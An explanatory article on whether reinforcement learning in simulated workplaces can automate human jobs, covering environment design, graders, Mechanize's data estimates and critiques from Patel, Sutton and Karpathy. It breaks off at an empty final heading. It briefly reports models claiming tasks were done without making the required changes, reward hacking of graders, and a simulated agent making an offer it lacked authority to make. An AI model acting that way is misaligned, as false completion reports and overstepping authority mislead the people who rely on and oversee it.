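# Can reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces lead to the full automation of human jobs?

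## What a simulated workplace is and what full automation would require

Reinforcement learning (RL) in simulated workplaces trains AI models to do office work. Developers build a software copy of a workplace, with its files, applications, records and sometimes its staff. A language model attempts assignments inside the copy, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the first model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies that develop the leading models, usually called labs, already train this way on programming and increasingly on clerical and professional work. People in the field disagree about whether the method will lead to better assistants or to systems that take over entire jobs.

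The ambitious version of the claim dates from 17 April 2025, when Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a startup that would build such workplaces with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". They expected most of the value of AI to come from ordinary labour, and they named five shortcomings that kept the models of the time from doing it. The announcement does not define them. In the sense the field usually gives them, they are:

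- Unreliability: a model that completes an assignment on one attempt may fail the same assignment on the next, so somebody has to check its work.
- Weak long-context ability: a model makes poorer use of information as the material in front of it grows, for instance when the fact it needs sits in the middle of a year of correspondence.
- Poor agency: a model has trouble choosing its own next step, using the tools at hand and getting round obstacles unless a person steers it.
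- Poor multimodality: a model handles screenshots, diagrams, sound and video worse than text, which is a handicap with software that people operate by looking and clicking.
- Failure at long-term plans: over hours or days of work a model loses sight of the goal or builds on its own early mistakes.

Barnett and his co-founders proposed that models learn the missing abilities through RL in simulations that include long assignments without clear criteria for success, coordination with other people, and interruptions that force a change of priorities.

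### One office task, from message to score

A language model can already read and write before this training starts, because pretraining has taught it to predict text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which RL changes in a repeated cycle. The model receives an instruction and makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. A grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm updates the weights based on the score. The model acts in a software world called the RL environment. Each task in that environment consists of an instruction, a starting state and a grader.

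Suppose the model works as an account administrator at a laboratory equipment supplier. A colleague in sales writes that a customer, Hallam Instruments, has moved. The colleague asks the model to change the billing address on the account to the one in the new contract, leave the delivery address as it is, and send an email when this is done.

The environment for this task contains a mailbox, a chat application, a file store with the contract in it, and a customer database. A good one also contains things that can mislead, such as a second customer called Hallam Optics, last year's contract with the old address, and a similar request that someone answered on Monday. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft simulator that produces such material systematically. It first generates a company's employees, projects and dated events. From these it derives one employee's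 mail, chats, calendar, files and business records as they would stand on a particular day, with open requests mixed in among answered ones and ones meant for colleagues. The model is given no assignment and has to work out from the mailbox what the employee owes to whom.

The model has access to only part of this world. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 business tasks from the software company Salesforce, it can read the visible conversation, the descriptions of its tools and the results those tools return, but not the full database or the conditions for success. A tool is a command such as "search accounts" or "update record". *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a customer-support environment built at Uber, separates tools that only read from tools that change something, so that the model must gather the facts before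 it acts. For the Hallam task, the model would search the chat, open the contract, look up the account, write the new address and send the email, reading each result before issuing the next command.

Then the grader runs. For tasks in business software, Chen and colleagues compare the workspace before and after the attempt. Every record that the task names must have reached the required state, no unrelated record may have changed, and the colleague who asked must have received an email. The grader ignores the model's own report that it has finished. Banerjee and colleagues show why a grader should check the records. In one attempt at a $15.50 checkout, the reply, the actions and their order were all correct, but the purchase had gone through twice and left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Arora and colleagues also compare the number of records at the start and end, to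 catch any that the model created along the way. Work with no single correct end state, such as a letter to an angry customer, needs another kind of grader, often a language model that scores the result against an expert's list of criteria. Any gap in a grader allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

Chen and colleagues gave full credit to just under half of 4,943 attempts by 17 models. In 17.9%, the model stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. In 10.2%, it acted on the wrong record, audience or channel, and in 5.3%, it said the work was done but had not made any change that the grader could credit.

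### How scores change the model

A training run has the model attempt the Hallam task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. What the update needs is a way to tell which of them to encourage, and a widely used answer is the group-relative method that the Chinese lab DeepSeek applied in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

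advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass and score 1 while the other 12 fail and score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the words and commands in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the updates steady, the method caps how much any one attempt can shift the model in a single update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The method scores each attempt only as a whole, so if a successful attempt included ten pointless searches, the update makes those more probable too.

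DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, with no worked solutions to imitate. The training system scored each attempt by fixed rules, either checking the final answer or running the code. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

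The cycle carries over to office work with few changes. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI, simulates an online seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, warranties and other items. The researchers trained the model GLM 4.6, which made 16 attempts at each training task, each in its own copy of the firm. A second language model judged the final reply against criteria written by experts, and the score was the share of criteria met. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, where a pass meant meeting every criterion. Those 150 tasks came from the same fictional firm, so we can't tell from this gain alone how the model would do at another employer.

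### Why a task must be neither too hard nor too easy

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every score equals the average (0 or 1), so every advantage is zero. (In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The comparison then contributes nothing to the update, and the model learns nothing from the task despite the computing time used.

People who build and buy environments treat this as a quality standard. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, and several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If a model passes a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − (1 − p)^64. That chance is about 73% at a pass rate of 2%, but only about 6% at 0.1%, where about 94 in every 100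 groups contain no success and are wasted. If exactly one of 64 attempts scored pass or fail succeeds, its advantage is nearly +8, which gives it a large influence on the update.

The same thing happens when the pass rate is high. A model that passes a task 99% of the time will pass all 64 attempts in slightly more than half of the groups, and the rare failures that an employer would most like to remove are also rare in training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested replacing a task with harder ones once its pass rate reaches about 70%, but keeping some tasks with a 0% pass rate, since they can become learnable after some training on the rest.

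One way to help a model that fails every attempt is to give partial credit, as Mehta and colleagues did, because failed attempts can still differ in how close they come to success. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) proposes first training the model on recordings of human professionals at work, so that it sometimes succeeds when RL starts.

### What companies build, and who buys it

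Labs first used RL on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. A typical coding environment is a repository (the folder that holds a program and its history) saved at a point when some of its tests fail, and the model's task is to make them pass. Barber and Denain also describe a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates; a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it looks up company growth rates; and a copy of Excel, where it builds a table of revenue by region. One copy can be used for hundreds of tasks. Their interviewees saw office routines like these, including expense reports and customer databases, as a major area of growth, though a researcher at one lab complained that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

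*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 companies building these environments in January 2026. The products they copy include food-delivery sites, Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and Microsoft OneDrive. Builders can combine several of these copies into one workplace and then interrupt the model, for example by sending a Slack message halfway through a programming task to ask for a different feature. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a set of tests for the software company Zapier, also combines applications, and a single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat application.

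Simulated people are a newer addition to simulated workplaces. Training a sales model on real customers is risky, so *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) uses a language model to play customers with fixed traits, such as price sensitivity or scepticism. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) has 482 simulated colleagues spread over 100 workdays, each with a role, a degree of authority and goals that may conflict with the model's. Its clock advances 30 seconds with every turn the model takes, so the model can miss a deadline.

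CoworkerBench and several of the environments above are tests, which differ from training environments mostly in how their scores are used. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one. Most training environments are kept private under exclusive contracts, so much of the public detail comes from published tests. OpenEnv, however, is an open effort to standardise the interface between models and environments. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) explains that one command starts an attempt, and another submits an action and returns what the model sees next, along with a score. The article also reports that in a calendar environment from the data company Turing, models succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the exact calendar identifier and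 about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary words, as a colleague would.

These copies vary in how much of a company they contain. *WorkWorlds* (2026) argues against building an environment around a task, because a real employee works with databases and histories that existed long before the assignment. Its environment is a pharmaceutical company rebuilt from donated records, with tasks added only afterward. *MiniCorp* (2026) similarly criticizes most workplace tests for covering one bounded piece of work with no lasting company around it.

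Sellers of environments include startups, older suppliers of human-labelled data such as Surge and Mercor, and software companies that know their own products. Mechanize sells environments to leading labs and does not train models. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in finance, human resources and healthcare administration. Bespoke Labs' investors include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment companies, that OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and that separate teams at Google DeepMind bought separately. Labs also build environments in-house.

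### Four things "automation" can mean

A pass rate measures only how far a single task has been automated. If a model corrects the Hallam account on nearly every attempt, nobody needs to make that correction by hand.

A larger claim is that AI can automate most of a job's tasks, but even then the job could survive or grow. Erdil and colleagues give the example of compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions. People now write only a tiny fraction of all machine code, yet the number of software engineers has grown over the past 25 years. In the short term, they expect AI to change the focus of engineers' work without removing the need for engineers, who may spend more of their time planning features, testing and coordinating across teams. Kourabi and Patel expect something similar for expert work in the near term, but see call centres and other repetitive jobs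 as likely exceptions.

A job is fully automated when AI carries out all of its responsibilities. Barres and colleagues quote Luis Garicano's line that "the task is not the job", because a firm hires someone for a bundle of tasks and for how they act among people who want different things. They distinguish technical difficulty, which remains even when the model has a clear goal, the information it needs and permission to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from the people around the work. In one of their simulated workdays, the model plays a television programming director and offers an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has approved it. Writing the email is easy, but it is harder to recognise that the director doesn't have the authority to make the offer.

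Erdil and colleagues would consider software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need people with that expertise at all. They think this will take a "drop-in remote worker", a system that can replace a person in any remote job as flexibly as a new hire. Software engineering could therefore be one of the last office jobs to disappear, even if it is one of the first to have many of its tasks automated.

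Taken literally, "the full automation of the economy" means automating all jobs, including nursing, plumbing and warehouse work. The environments described here are software, so a model that trains in them gets no practice at lifting a patient or wiring a house. Even a perfect drop-in remote worker would leave those jobs to people or to robots trained in some other way.

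## The case for training in simulated workplaces

Mechanize's founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, believe that AI models fail at whole jobs mainly because they have lacked suitable material to learn from. Models learned to write and answer questions from internet text, but got little practice at working. RL can provide that practice, though the founders say it has so far produced skill only at the particular tasks that labs trained on. They attribute this narrowness to a shortage of data rather than a flaw in the learning method, and they expect it to fade once models train in thousands of varied environments.

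### Why the founders blame the data

In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues wrote that models already outperformed most software engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to keep them "on a very short leash" in real projects, even though the models had been trained on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Erdil and colleagues agree with sceptics that current learning algorithms get much less out of each example than a human brain does, but they don't agree that this dooms the whole approach. They cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, in AI research, general methods that use huge amounts of computing have beaten methods that researchers design by hand. On this view, a system that learns inefficiently can still succeed if it gets enough of the right examples.

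Proponents compare automating office work in 2025 to training GPT-4 on only the text data available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, that training would have failed for lack of text. The internet later supplied the text, but no comparable source of data exists for office work.

Erdil gave an example of the gap in an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and investor in Mechanize. Anthropic's model Claude had learned enough about the video game Pokémon Red from the internet that it could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, one of the game's caves. When Claude played the game itself, it didn't act on this knowledge and got stuck in the cave for 48 hours. The same gap would affect the account administrator from the previous section. The web has plenty of guides to customer databases, but few records of someone working through a morning's messages,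 noticing that there are two customers called Hallam, and checking which one has moved.

### From narrow practice to general skill

A model that practises on only a few tasks during RL can overfit, which means it learns the quirks of those tasks instead of general abilities. For example, a model that trains at only one simulated company can raise its score by memorising which menu holds the billing addresses. If it trains at a thousand companies with different software, it gains very little from memorising menus and more from habits that help at every company, such as reading the contract before editing the record. This is roughly what Erdil and colleagues mean when they predict that richer and more diverse environments will push training towards general abilities and away from overfitting.

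In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare the current state of reinforcement learning (RL) to that of language models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Developers then usually pretrained a model on general text and trained it again for each use, such as translation. GPT-3 could take on a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and it often did better than the specialised models. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that labs using RL still laboriously tune models on narrow tasks, and that these models perform poorly outside them. They expect training across thousands of environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

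Another Mechanize essay, *Sweatshop Data Is Over* (2025), supports the emphasis on data by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero was trained with more computing power but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, produce code and translate. The essay attributes most of the difference to training data. The comparison shows that computing power alone doesn't make a system broadly capable, but it is weaker evidence that data does, because the two systems also differed in design and in how they learned. AlphaGo Zero played against itself under fixed rules, while GPT-3 predicted the next piece of a text. A fairer test would keep the algorithm the same and change only the variety of environments.

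The founders acknowledge that the analogy with GPT-3 also has a practical weakness. Text already existed in enormous quantities, and each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next. For RL, somebody has to build every environment and grader. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to writing the whole training corpus by hand before every pretraining run.

The environments of early 2025 fell far short of what the argument requires. Erdil and colleagues likened them to learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once. The usual tool for connecting models to the chat application Slack had no search or notifications. Some of this has since changed. For example, one of the 2026 tests in the previous section has 482 simulated colleagues. Grading was a harder problem, because graders could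 check whether code passed its tests but could not easily check whether it would be maintainable, or whether the model had correctly interpreted the request of a customer who didn't quite know what to ask for.

Erdil and his co-founders would train a model first on recordings of professionals, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then with RL. They note that neither human data alone nor RL from a random starting point would have produced the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They expect that models trained this way will eventually also learn from their successes and failures in real workplaces, without custom graders.

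### The estimate of 10,000 years

How much practice would a "GPT-3 moment" take? Barnett and his co-founders measure it in task time, meaning how long people would need to do all the tasks in the training set once. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which by their figures trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem:

600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

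They put the computing for R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. To match what leading labs were spending on pretraining, RL would need about 6 × 10^26, a thousand times as much. If task time grows in proportion:

5.7 years × 1,000 ≈ 5,700 years

The founders round this to 6,000 years and conclude that the likely order of magnitude is 10,000 years. For comparison, they estimate that people writing at normal speed would need tens of thousands of years to produce the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3's training text.

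These are years of round-the-clock effort. A calendar year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so 6,000 years of task time equals about 26,000 working years, and 10,000 equals about 44,000. The founders say that 10,000 years is about the effort that went into Windows Server 2008, the video game GTA V or the operating system Red Hat Linux 7.1. But estimates of that kind normally count working years. If these do, a training set with 10,000 years of task time would hold the work of about four such projects.

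Whether a thousand times the computing would use up a thousand times the task time depends on how labs train. The computing in an RL run is roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the computing per attempt. The attempts at each task depend on the group size (how many attempts the method compares at once) and the number of epochs (passes through the whole set of tasks). The founders assume that both are the same as for DeepSeek-R1. If labs instead made four times as many attempts at each task, the same computing would use up only about 1,500 years of task time. The calculation also holds only if each minute of human work takes the model as much computing in an office as in mathematics, which may not be true when the model has to read long documents and the results of many tools.

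The starting figures are uncertain as well. The DeepSeek run described in the previous section could have used at most about 333,000 different questions, with 16 attempts at each. At five minutes per question, that gives about three years of task time. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) later put R1's group size, the number of attempts per question, at 64 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Barnett and his co-founders say they have little data on future group sizes and epochs, so their figure is best taken as a guess to the nearest power of ten.

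Even by a rough estimate, supplying enough tasks would be difficult. Ten thousand years of task time is about a billion five-minute problems, or about 550,000 tasks that would each take a person a month of work. Mechanize says on a recruitment page that one engineer is responsible for each task, and that a typical task takes about a week to build. The company had around 35 staff. If each of them had built one month-long task a week, the full set would have taken about 300 years.

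### Replication training

In June 2025, the founders responded to this shortage with a method they call replication training, which turns existing software into tasks. Each task consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, which is a working program that meets the specification. The model has to write its own program with exactly the same behaviour.

Barnett and his co-founders suggest starting with simple command-line tools for obscure forms of encryption. The grader could run the original and the AI's copy on the same files with the same passwords and compare the results. A small mistake in an encryption program can change the whole output, so a nearly correct copy would not pass. Later tasks could use websites, professional software and games. Replication training would reuse the world's existing software, just as pretraining reused books and forum posts written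 for other purposes.

The founders hope that such tasks will teach a model to read long instructions closely, carry them out without errors, notice and fix its own earlier mistakes, and keep working instead of settling for a merely plausible solution. The largest tasks would take human developers months. This training targets several of the shortcomings listed in Mechanize's launch statement, especially unreliability and failure at long-term plans. It is less relevant to the rest of a job, because a replication task has an unusually clear criterion for success and a model can complete it without speaking to anyone.

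The inventors of replication training also note that writing tests to cover all of a program's behaviour takes a lot of engineering, and that engineers seldom copy software exactly, except when they move a program to a new platform, rewrite an ageing system, or rebuild a product without using its original code. They doubt that replication training will be the last step before the full automation of labour. They expect it to produce systems that can complete very complex software projects from precise designs, but not necessarily systems that can manage people or make plans outside software. They think it could lead to a method that nobody has invented yet, as pretraining led to replication training.

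By August 2025, the founders were stressing quality over quantity. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, they predicted that within about a year labs would turn away from tasks generated by a program or written by large numbers of low-paid contractors. They estimated that the computing cost of a single task was heading towards $2,400 over its lifetime, so a lab would waste money by training on poor tasks. Using fewer, better tasks is compatible with the 10,000-year figure only if each task becomes very long, because a small number of five-minute problems can't add up to thousands of years.

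Mechanize's recruitment page describes work closer to the August essay than to mass replication. A good task is difficult in several ways. The model might have to question a simulated stakeholder at length to track down a subtle display bug, or test a new feature with no list of what to look for. Each task comes with an explanation of why leading models fail at it, based on many recorded attempts. The company welcomes failures in which the model settled an ambiguity itself when it should have asked the people affected. It rejects failures caused by the grader. In one example, a model scored zero for uploading its work to its own copy of a project because the instruction could be read two ways. Engineers spend most of their time making graders fair and consistent. AI already does part of the work of creating tasks, and the company expects it to do more. If it does, the 300-year calculation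 will become too pessimistic.

### What the founders concede, and their dates

The founders want to automate the whole economy, but they have been cautious about timing. They think AI will probably take over a large share of other white-collar work before the last software engineering jobs disappear. As AI takes over coding, they think many engineers could move into product management or leadership, until AI can do those jobs too.

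In the April 2025 interview, Erdil expected a drop-in remote worker, a system that could do "literally everything" people do remotely, in about 2045. Besiroglu expected it five years or 20% sooner. Both thought that more optimistic forecasters underestimate how much jobs involve. Erdil said that booking flights takes up only a small part of travel agents' time, so a model that books flights doesn't replace them.

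Besiroglu also made a rough argument from computing power. Over the previous decade, the computing power used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had gained about one major ability, such as language or complex games, for every three. He thought that perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before AI took up a sizeable share of world output, which by the same rule would allow about one more major ability. But he listed three that might be missing: coherence over very long tasks, agency, and full multimodal understanding. He also expected agency to need years of further innovation in training and hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, a month later, that the weakness of RL is "essentially a data problem". If Besiroglu was right in April, better environments are necessary, but other things will also hold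 back progress.

The founders didn't all agree on dates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a discussion from their time at Epoch AI about when AI would push US economic growth above 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060.

Erdil has since moved his dates closer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives his median for full automation as 2040, as of late November. The earlier forecast covered only remote work, so the two may not refer to quite the same event. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In April 2025 he thought AI was still very far from being able to pick up and play an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online games shop, but in November 2026 he expected systems that could beat any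 game on Steam by the following year.

### What became of Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had all worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study and forecast AI progress. Their new company, Mechanize, had a hostile reception. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, who called Besiroglu "a traitor". Other critics asked whether Epoch's research had been helping labs build more powerful models. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes the company's market as the world's wages, which it puts at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform, but this describes an economy that is not yet fully automated. If wages fell,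 he said, people could have other income, such as rents, dividends and government welfare.

Mechanize says on its website that it currently focuses on software engineering and that its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, writes that the company chose software engineering because code can be graded. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) that Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026. In May, Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test that gives a model 24 hours to write software that imitates a Game Boy Advance console.

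On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively, and Mechanize would remain a separate company. The sources said that the terms could still change. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) linked Google's interest to the general view that Google's coding agents were worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

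On 12 September, the Chinese site IT之家 relayed a Business Insider report that the deal had gone through (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Erdil's move is more directly confirmed, since Patel introduced him in November as a researcher at Google DeepMind. IT之家 wrote that Mechanize had lost its founding team, which would include Barnett, and would continue under a new chief executive. It gave only the $1.5 billion price from the earlier talks, so the final price is unclear.

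The $1.5 billion figure comes from negotiations, but it is three times Mechanize's valuation in April and about $43 million for each of its roughly 35 staff. It suggests that Google, which had fallen behind in coding, put a very high value on people who can build difficult programming tasks and grade them well. Google would have had that reason to pay even if simulated workplaces only ever produced better coding assistants. The tasks on Mechanize's recruitment page were all in software engineering, so the price is weak evidence about whether the same training would work for accountants or office managers. The former Mechanize staff at Google reportedly work mostly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of RL, to make Google's models more competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

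## The case that a worker must learn on the job

Mechanize's founders expect practice in thousands of simulated firms to prepare a model for a real one. Critics answer that much of what makes an employee useful is specific to one firm, and that people learn it there over months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made this argument since June 2025. Researchers use the term continual learning for a model's ability to make lasting improvements from experience after it has gone into use.

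### The first week and the sixth month

Suppose the laboratory equipment supplier hires a person, Rosa, as its account administrator. In her first week she can change a billing address, because the steps are much the same in any customer database, but she has to ask a colleague about nearly every request. By her sixth month she rarely asks. In week two, Sales corrected her for acting on a "signed" contract that only the customer had signed, so she now waits for the second signature. Three weeks after she changed Hallam Instruments' account, an invoice came back, and she learned that the company rejects invoices whose address differs from the one on its purchase order. She can also tell which of the regional manager's urgent messages are really urgent, though she would struggle to explain how.

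If the firm uses a language model instead, the model normally starts its sixth month with the same weights it had in its first week. The firm can give it old messages or a file of notes to read, but Patel doubts that these can replace what Rosa did.

Patel's doubts come from spending more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays, as he described in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). These are short text tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The models improved within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, their suggestions for the next ones were good, but the following session started from nothing. Summaries of earlier work helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it because the session summary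 left out the reason for the change. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next beginner, who could not learn to play from them however good they were.

Patel doesn't think pre-built environments fill the gap. His video editors became very good by noticing what worked with the audience, without anyone building them an environment for each part of the job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that the model would have to learn how this particular lab prepares its slides, and that the lab has many other small jobs like this, each of which would need its own training. Rosa's work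 is full of such jobs too. No environment company could have known about Hallam's invoices, and even if one had, Hallam might have changed the rule by the time the company had built a task about them.

Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, labs gain little by paying for environments that teach Excel and web browsing, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. In June 2025 he thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He has since moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2030, because he expects AI to speed up AI research, but he still sees the lack of on-the-job learning as the obstacle. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize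 problems, but it can't be my video editor".

The dilemma is weaker than the examples. It makes sense for a lab to train a model once to use a common tool and then copy it, as Patel grants, even if every copy could have learned the tool at work. Models may also learn how to learn by practicing in simulated environments, in which case the labs aren't wasting their money. But however well a lab trains a model, the model will still have to learn particulars about its employer.

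People also disagree about how often the inability to learn on the job is what holds models back. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that learning on the job is very useful, but that something else limits models first on most useful tasks. At the time, models could not match what a programmer does in three hours, which is too short for much of Rosa's kind of learning. He guessed that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a little RL would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

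### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of RL, makes a more radical case, partly with his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call for agents that learn from one continuing stream of experience over years, whereas language models mostly work in short, separate episodes. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For Rosa's job, that would mean counting the invoices that come back and the payments that arrive on time, and relying less on an expert's opinion of whether she handled an account well. They argue that an expert's opinion limits what the agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a better method that the expert fails to appreciate. They note that earlier RL agents mastered Go, poker and StarCraft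 in simulators but never moved from those closed problems to open-ended ones. A simulated workplace is far richer than a Go board, but it also has a fixed world and a score that somebody defined in advance.

Consequences often arrive late, as Hallam's rejected invoice did. Sutton's answer, which he explained in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, is temporal difference learning. The agent learns to predict how well things will turn out, and a change in the prediction serves as an immediate signal. In its simplest form:

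signal for a step = reward received + prediction after the step − prediction before it

Suppose an assistant estimates a 0.7 chance that an invoice will be paid promptly. It then compares the address on the invoice with the purchase order, corrects it, and raises its estimate to 0.9. No money has arrived, so the signal is 0 + 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2. The update reinforces the check weeks before the payment arrives. The group-relative method described earlier gives the whole attempt one score, so it can't identify the useful step. But the assistant must first learn to predict prompt payment, and that takes experience of invoices that were sent back.

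Sutton and Patel agree that nobody can put everything into a model beforehand. Under what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, the world is vastly larger than any agent, so a worker has to learn the habits of particular colleagues by working with them. Patel would start with a language model and add the ability to learn. Sutton thinks this is the wrong foundation, because a language model learns what a person would say and has no goal that would let it tell a good action from a bad one. Patel objected that models trained to win mathematics olympiads do seem to have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its consequences follow from known rules, while in the rest of the world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

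The joint paper is milder than this. Silver and Sutton think that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and in a footnote they count "in-context" adaptation as RL. By that definition, a model that reads feedback on its past work and does better is learning from experience, even if its weights don't change. Sutton has since become stricter. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, he dismissed the memory features of current assistants, saying "Their weights never change."

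In the same interview, Javed called any simulation of the world "microscopic". Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads, apparently with success. Javed answered that engineers must have kept finding differences from the real world and correcting the simulator by hand, and that few problems justify a large team of engineers. He would have the agent build its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it. Still, the example supports Mechanize's case, since most of the training for a real job took place in simulation. Whether the same approach can work for office jobs depends partly on how much more firms differ from one another than roads do.

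### Karpathy's doubts about the reward

In an August 2025 post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, described himself as "bullish on environments" and "bearish on reinforcement learning". Unlike text, an environment lets a model act and observe the results. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports that he sees the main challenge as building a large, varied and high-quality set of environments. Mechanize's founders hold a similar view, but according to the same article, Karpathy considers reward functions "super sus" because they are unreliable and easy to game.

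According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's summary of an interview with Patel that October, Karpathy objects that RL strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. He believes people learn intellectual work more deliberately, by reflecting on what they did. He therefore expects the missing abilities to require new algorithms rather than RL on more kinds of tasks. This contradicts Mechanize's founders, who blame the data. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy's standard for an agent is "an employee or an intern that you would hire". He thought it would take about a decade to reach.

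Karpathy doesn't share Sutton's faith in learning from experience alone either. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) reports his view that animals are born with abilities that evolution produced and that trial and error in one lifetime could not. He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the game-playing agents of the 2010s were a misstep, whereas Silver and Sutton list them among the achievements of RL.

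### How training or notes might answer the objection

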